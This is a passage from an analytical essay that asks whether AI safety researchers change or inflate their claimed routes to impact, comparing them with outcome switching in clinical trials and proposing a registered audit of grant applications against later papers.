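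The most detailed defence from someone he criticises predates his essay and comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that the engineering experience would help with later safety methods, and that a safety community which avoided anything commercially useful would have trouble putting its ideas into practice. He believed avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt.

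A commenter on that post found the claim about profits hard to believe, because RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Ngo also cites an OpenAI result in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times larger that had learned by imitation. He acknowledges that this result probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because the developers had trained the smaller model to please the people rating it.

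Geoffrey Irving, who worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute, was more divided. In a statement that Ngo quotes, he said that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments that the benefits outweighed this risk were "correct in many cases", but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

Nobody can check these arguments against a world in which the researchers chose differently. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people reasoned badly, based largely on his memory and what he infers about their motives. He says prestige was a large part of his own motive for joining OpenAI. After seeing further evidence, he withdrew a claim that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper.

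Some of Ngo's inferences are open to other explanations. He takes it as significant evidence of insincerity that safety researchers at three companies all built larger language models and then added RLHF. But several of them moved between those companies and could have taken a sincere belief with them. Many of his examples also concern reasons people gave when they chose a project. That may be motivated reasoning, but it is impact rationalization only if they supplied or replaced the reason afterwards. Ngo's essay is useful as testimony from someone who was there, and it describes a plausible way for impact claims to go wrong, but it does not measure how often they do.

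Another researcher supported part of the charge in the comments. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to write about them. It got almost no credit for this, he wrote, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He thinks that when incentives conflict with people's beliefs, the beliefs usually shift until the rewarded choice seems harmless or even helpful. If he is right, researchers can sincerely make impact claims that they would not have believed without the incentive.

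### Recording plans in advance

Ngo suggests that people publicly state which beliefs an important decision depends on, and say so when a belief turns out to be wrong or their reasons change. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities, its staff and others could have responded more easily when the company began to do so. A public statement of how work is expected to have an impact would serve the same purpose as a trial's registered primary outcome.

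*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal for registering experiments in which language models play the part of human participants, for example in economic games. Researchers have to choose a model, write the prompts and decide what to do when the model refuses to answer. Each new attempt may take seconds and cost a few cents, much less than in a study with people, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one.

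To show how much this matters, she simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. She ran 2,430 versions, varying details such as the model, the wording of the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some a strong effect in the opposite direction. By choosing among them, a researcher could report that three models from different developers all behaved like humans. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between models, but a reader who saw only one version would not know about it.

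In Vaccaro's template, researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome and the rule for discarding answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This matters because a researcher could run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register it the next day. Clinical trial registries can at least compare the registration date with the date the first patient joined. Outsiders may have no way to tell when a researcher first prompted a model, so the template relies more on researchers' honesty.

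It is unclear how many AI researchers register their plans. Vaccaro describes the norms for disclosure in AI experiments as underdeveloped, but some recent audits followed at least part of the practice of registration. Joshi and colleagues set their targets for agreement in advance and reported missing one. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their whole audit, including their failed prediction about negative conclusions. They also listed their departures from the plan. They had replaced the language model they had planned to use for coding, mainly because another was cheaper and could cover more papers, and they had skipped one planned analysis because they lacked records of past prices.

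## What do these findings predict about unregistered impact claims in AI safety research?

If AI safety researchers behave like the researchers auditors have studied, they change the main impact route in roughly a third of projects and seldom say so. It is much harder to predict whether the changes tend to make the work look better. These predictions rest on analogy, because nobody seems to have audited AI safety researchers' impact claims. An audit of about 85 projects could test the predicted rate of change.

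### The argument

The analogy has two premises and a conclusion:

- Researchers change what counts as success, and describe weak results favourably, wherever they have many outcomes to choose from, gain from success and don't expect anyone to check their plans.
- AI safety researchers are in that position when they make impact claims.
- So they probably change and inflate their impact claims too.

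The general premise is well supported, at least for how often plans change. Auditors have found undisclosed changes in medicine, management, psychology, political science and economics, so the cause can't be peculiar to drug trials. Such changes also seem to be less common when journals change the conditions, as they do with registered reports.

"Wherever" is too strong, though, because in preregistered psychology studies, the hypotheses that researchers added or changed weren't clearly more likely to be statistically significant than the rest. Researchers in most fields may change their plans, but not always in their own favour. No one has varied the three conditions one at a time either, so a field with only two of them might look quite different.

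AI safety researchers can choose from many routes to impact. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for how understanding models' inner workings might reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, developers could check a finished model for deception before releasing it. Regulators could write better rules if companies had tools for auditing models. Researchers could use examples of misbehaving models to convince sceptics or build support for slowing AI development. The team in the earlier invented example, whose lie-detecting probe failed on new questions, could have found its sentence about regulators on this list.

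A long list of routes to impact isn't evidence of bad faith. Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours, warned that some routes overlap substantially, and later argued that having several in mind is better than reasoning backwards from one specific and fragile route. That is sensible advice for choosing research, since nobody knows which dangers will materialise. But it makes impact claims harder to check, because readers can't tell whether a researcher has switched main routes if the researcher never named one.

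Some researchers also choose an area before they decide how their work in it could have an impact. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a 2023 workshop session where many attendees were already excited about studying the insides of models. The organiser wanted to help them work out what they were aiming for and why. The exercise is useful if participants write down their answer before they have results. A participant who later presented that answer as their original reason for entering the field would be rationalizing.

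Funders reward researchers for having a route to impact. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical work. In *Automating research and forecasting*, the Foresight Institute asks applicants to show clearly how their work will promote beneficial uses of AI, with particular attention to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Neither funder rewards anyone for changing that route later, and a grantmaker might respect a candid account of failure. The analogy with clinical trials assumes researchers expect a success story to help them win the next grant or job. They probably do, but nobody has measured how much it helps.

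Public checks on impact claims are rare. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a register linked to a journal that would publish null results, much like a registered report. The register would cover experimental protocols, which need not include a route to impact. Sempere (2021) came closest to a public check on impact in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which looks up 23 grants from a fund that supports AI safety and related work, at least two years after the fund had paid them.

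| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done this. But Sempere asked whether the grants had succeeded, not whether the grantees had changed their reasons, and funders may check more in private. Medicine is not much better at acting on audit findings. Of the 89 audits in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, only one involved an attempt to correct the discrepancies.

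### How easily a new route turns up

Suppose a project does nothing to reduce risk, and its team can think of six impact routes. Each route independently has a 15% chance of looking plausible once the results are in. By the same formula used for false positives among outcomes, the chance that at least one route looks plausible is 1 − 0.85^6, or 62%. The table gives this chance for other inputs.

| Chance that one route looks plausible | 3 routes | 6 routes | 19 routes |
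|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 62% |
| 15% | 39% | 62% | 95% |
| 30% | 66% | 88% | Over 99% |

All of these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has counted how many routes to impact a typical team considers or measured how often one of them looks plausible when the project is useless. Plausibility also has no conventional threshold, as statistical significance does, so authors and readers decide for themselves what is plausible.

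The routes are unlikely to be independent either. A probe that fails on new questions is less useful to both developers and regulators, and if all six routes depended entirely on that one result, the chance would stay at 15%. But some routes work in opposite directions. The team can present the probe as a lie detector if it succeeds, or as a warning against trusting lie detectors if it fails, which makes them more likely to have something to claim than the formula implies.

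A plausible route to reducing risk is weak evidence of a project's impact if the team could pick the route afterwards. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 projects would reduce risk by the route their teams named at the start, and that this route still looks plausible afterwards for 80% of them. If every team keeps to its named route, 160 useful projects and 120 of the 800 useless ones have a plausible route, so a reader who sees one should be 57% confident that the project is useful. If every team can choose among six routes, 182 useful projects and 498 useless ones have a plausible route, and the reader's confidence should be 27%, only slightly above the initial 20%.

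### Six predictions

Some of the predictions below could be right and others wrong. Each confidence figure is a rough judgement of how likely a good test is to confirm that prediction. A result between the predicted one and the one that would refute it would leave the prediction in doubt.

| Prediction | Nearest evidence | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main impact route changes in 20% to 50% of projects | Primary outcomes differed in about a third of trials | 65% | A rate under 10% |
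| Authors declare fewer than a fifth of the changes | 4% to 19% of studies with a changed outcome disclosed one | 70% | Authors declare more than half |
| Routes change more often after disappointing results than after encouraging ones | 49% to 66% of changed outcomes in trials favoured significance | 55% | An equal or lower rate after disappointing results |
| At least a third of summaries of disappointing work claim more than the results support | Spin in roughly half of abstracts of null trials | 75% | A share under 15% |
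| Inflated summaries raise experts' ratings of the work by less than one point in ten, and other readers' by more | 0.07 and 0.71 points for doctors, about 2 for patients | 60% | No effect on non-experts in a trial able to detect half a point |
| Publishing a dated statement that nobody checks prevents less than a quarter of undeclared changes | Registration alone made almost no difference in economics or psychology | 65% | It prevents half or more |

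The range for changed routes is wide because the rates in medicine vary. The British comparison of grant applications with later case studies points towards the lower end, but it covered only successful projects and left out the steps between research and benefit.

Low disclosure is easier to predict, because it turned up in nearly every audit of trials, whether or not the changes were biased. A trial team that changes its primary outcome knows that it had one, but an AI safety team may remember its original reasons only vaguely, and so may not notice that it has anything to declare.

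The evidence on whether these changes tend to favour the work is much weaker. A better test is to compare how often teams change their routes to impact after disappointing results and after encouraging ones. The share of changes that look favourable would not settle the question, just as it did not in trials. A team that is not trying to flatter its work should change routes about equally often in both cases, unless it learns more from disappointing results.

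Inflated summaries are the safest prediction because two audits of AI papers, one by Joshi and colleagues and one of tests on outdated models, have already found something similar. Those audits covered technical claims, which authors can check against data. Authors have less to restrain them when they describe benefits that nobody has measured. The 75% figure depends on coders agreeing about what counts as inflated, and they have often disagreed.

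Testing the effect on readers would take an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign grant reviewers, donors and journalists to read one of two summaries of the same disappointing project, one of which adds an unsupported claim about how the work would improve AI safety. The effect on grant reviewers matters most, and nobody seems to have studied it. Grant reviewers may resemble the experienced trialists, whom spin influenced only slightly, but they also read many summaries quickly and seldom have the full results.

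A funder could test the last prediction with little effort, because it already holds a dated application from every grantee. It could publish a random half of the applications and later compare all the grantees' papers with their applications. If publication alone prevents most undeclared changes, the evidence from economics and psychology is a poor guide to AI safety. Telling a third group in advance about the comparison would show how much the checking adds.

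These findings suggest that the kinds of benefits researchers claim may change over time, rather than the number simply growing. NSF-funded researchers reported fewer broader impacts than they had proposed, and in *From intent to impact* only benefits to groups that were already advantaged became more common. An auditor who only counted claims would have missed most of the changes in Watts and colleagues' sample of environmental biology projects, where researchers proposed 534 benefits and reported 506. They never reported 47 of the 82 benefits they had proposed for under-represented groups, and they reported a considerable number of other kinds of benefits that they had not proposed.

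### Where the analogy is weakest

AI safety projects usually have no measured endpoint for their impact. This makes it easier to change the claimed route to impact, because there is no unfavourable result to explain. It also makes a change less necessary, because the original route can't visibly fail. The lack of an endpoint therefore points clearly towards more inflated summaries, but it could raise or lower the rate of switching.

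Much of the work is also exploratory. A team may train a model, notice something odd and spend six months on that instead. Routes will therefore change more often than in trials, and each change will be weaker evidence of bias. Confirmatory trials are a poor comparison for such projects. The management dissertations, where students had looser theories and more freedom, may be a better one.

An audit of impact claims will probably find fewer changes if it stops at the first paper than if it follows later accounts. When the paper comes out, nobody knows whether its proposed route to impact will work, so its authors have little reason to abandon that route. Five years later, they may know that developers never used the method, and by then they have written renewal applications, job talks and retrospectives in which they could describe a different route.

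Researchers also learn things that should change their minds. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, which evaluates the bank's development projects, found that restructuring projects during the pandemic contributed to better performance. AI changes so fast that a safety team that still held all its views from three years ago would be doing something wrong. Learning increases the number of changes and lowers the share that are biased, but it doesn't explain why anyone would leave a change undeclared.

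Some AI safety researchers do declare such changes. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given a day after he published two posts on the subject, Nanda described how his team had changed its view of how interpretability work could have an impact. Redwood Research publicly corrected its account of its injury filter. If this habit is common, authors will declare far more than a fifth of changes. But outsiders hear about the researchers who correct themselves, so these examples may not be representative. In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains that almost none of the people with the most influence over the field have published a retrospective on their own choices. He gives Christiano some credit for writing about RLHF, but finds the account defensive.

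Commenters on Ngo's essay disagreed about how common rationalizing is. One thought that everyone does it somewhat, and knew perhaps tens of people who could keep the danger sensibly in view despite incentives not to. Another replied that clearly not everyone rationalizes, since a participant in the discussion had said he cared far more about staying alive than about earning millions. Neither had data, and a sincere statement of priorities can't settle the question, because most trial investigators who left out outcomes were sincere too.

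### When the benefit turns up late

A critic could object that none of this matters if the research helps. If the failed probe leads regulators to stop relying on lie detectors, the public is safer whether the team planned this or thought of it on the last day.

The critic is right about benefits that someone has shown independently. Since at least 2005, World Bank evaluators have been able to count unintended results as additional achievements "if convincingly documented", under the Bank's *Harmonized Evaluation Criteria for ICR and OED Evaluations*. The Bank's newer checklist, in its Independent Evaluation Group's *Reference Annex Illustrative Examples for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (2024), requires the benefit to be truly unanticipated, supported by adequate evidence, attributable to the project and large enough to matter.

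Discovering a benefit late also weakens the evidence of the team's foresight, which matters to a funder deciding whether to trust its next plan. If the team expected to build a lie detector and helped regulators by accident, its success is weak evidence that it picks projects well. A funder who reads that helping regulators was the aim all along will be too confident in the team's next prediction.

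Late discovery also weakens claims that nobody has measured. If regulators have changed a rule and cited the probe, readers can judge the benefit from that. If the team writes only that its results could inform regulators, readers can judge the claim only by how plausible the route sounds, and the team chose that route because it sounded plausible. Most impact claims in AI safety are of this second kind when the paper appears.

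Evaluations often measure only the early steps between a project and the reduction in risk it is meant to produce. Sempere rated a grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected because his average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere added that the grant's value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which remained uncertain. The increase in views is a measured result regardless of when views were chosen as an outcome, but the reduction in risk is still a prediction.

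Anyone who counts the late benefits of safety research also has to count its late harms, such as the rush of AI investment that Ngo traces to WebGPT. If a safety team can claim credit for benefits it didn't plan, critics can hold it responsible for unintentionally speeding up AI development.

### The missing audit

An audit would compare what researchers said about a project's impact before they had results with what they said afterwards. It should start from the early statements and follow every project forward, including those that never produced a paper. Starting from published papers would leave out the failures, as the British comparison did.

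Usable early statements already exist. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives the reasoning behind 21 grants, and its *August 2019* (2019) does so for another 13. Not all of these grants paid for research, and in August the fund manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the summary. An auditor who relied on the summary might mistake a difference between the manager's view and the researcher's for a change in the researcher's view. The applications would be better evidence, if the fund and the applicants agreed to share them.

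NSF proposals are another source of earlier impact claims, because according to the NSF's *Broader impacts*, every proposal must include an impact statement. But outsiders usually see only the abstract of a funded project. Watts and colleagues found at least one broader impact in 96% of proposals but only 66% of the matching abstracts, and the proposals contained over two and a half times as many broader impacts in total. An auditor who relied on the abstracts would therefore count many claims as new when they were already in the proposals.

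The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked participants which research direction would reduce existential risk most, how it would do so and whether it could backfire. Their answers would be more useful for auditing whole research directions than single projects. To find later claims, auditors could start with *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), whose compilers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish.

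Coders should not know which statement came first. After a colleague removes names, dates and results from each document, one pair of coders could extract the main route, and another pair could judge whether two routes match. Some clues to the order will remain, because people write differently about plans and achievements. The auditors should therefore include control pairs in which both statements predate the results. Researchers describe the same plan differently on different days, and the controls would show how much of the apparent switching is only rewording.

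The coders would also need a fixed codebook, which the auditors should register before they begin. A good start is the set of categories Watts and colleagues used to record whether researchers proposed each benefit, reported it, or did both, and whether the reported version was larger or smaller than planned. An impact audit would add whether a route became or stopped being the main one, and whether the authors declared the change.

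World Bank evaluators have rules for rating projects whose objectives change. If a project's objectives become less ambitious, they rate it against both the old and the new objectives, and weight the two ratings by the money spent before and after the change. If a better measure replaces a poor one, they use only the new measure. The table applies these rules to invented AI safety projects.

| Change | Invented example | Judge the project against |
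|---|---|---|
| A less ambitious goal for the same money | A team promised a test for deception in deployed models and delivered a dataset | Both goals |
| A new measure chosen for convenience | A team reports a benchmark it was already running for another paper | Both measures |
| A better measure of the same goal | A team replaces a benchmark whose answers the model had memorised | The new measure |
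| A larger goal with extra money, which the team meets | A team extends a working test from one developer's models to three | The new goal |

These rules would help auditors decide which changes matter, but auditors should record every change before applying them. Otherwise a coder who likes the new route could describe it as a better version of the old one. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2020* (2020) offers another useful code for how far along the chain of effects an objective lies. A team that first promises safer models and later claims to have produced a widely cited method has moved to an easier goal, even if the topic is the same.

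Some early statements will be too vague to code. When a project's objective is vague, World Bank evaluators infer what it means from the project's targets, and auditors could do the same with milestones. If that fails, they should report the project as impossible to assess instead of dropping it. Sempere found very little information on 26% of the grants, and left out five other grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. Sempere also kept most of the verdicts private, partly because a bad public review could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks. An audit with several coders could let researchers correct mistakes before publishing its sheets without names.

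The number of projects needed depends on the precision wanted. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance d either side of a proportion p, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If a third of projects change their main route and the auditors want to be within ten percentage points, p is 0.33 and d is 0.10. The required sample is 3.84 × 0.222 / 0.01, or about 85 projects, which would give an interval of roughly 23% to 43%. The 34 grants from the fund's two 2019 rounds would give a wider interval of about 17% to 49%. If a quarter of projects could not be assessed, the auditors would need to start with about 115. Auditing them would take around 800 hours at seven hours each, the time the slowest trials in COMPare took.

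With 85 projects, the auditors could also roughly estimate how often authors disclose changes. The sample should contain about 28 changed routes. If authors had declared four of them, the interval for the disclosure rate would run from about 6% to 32%, which would rule out that most authors declare their changes. The sample would be too small to measure bias well. If half of the projects had disappointing results, the auditors could estimate the difference in switching rates between the two halves only to within 20 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to ten points would take around 340 projects.
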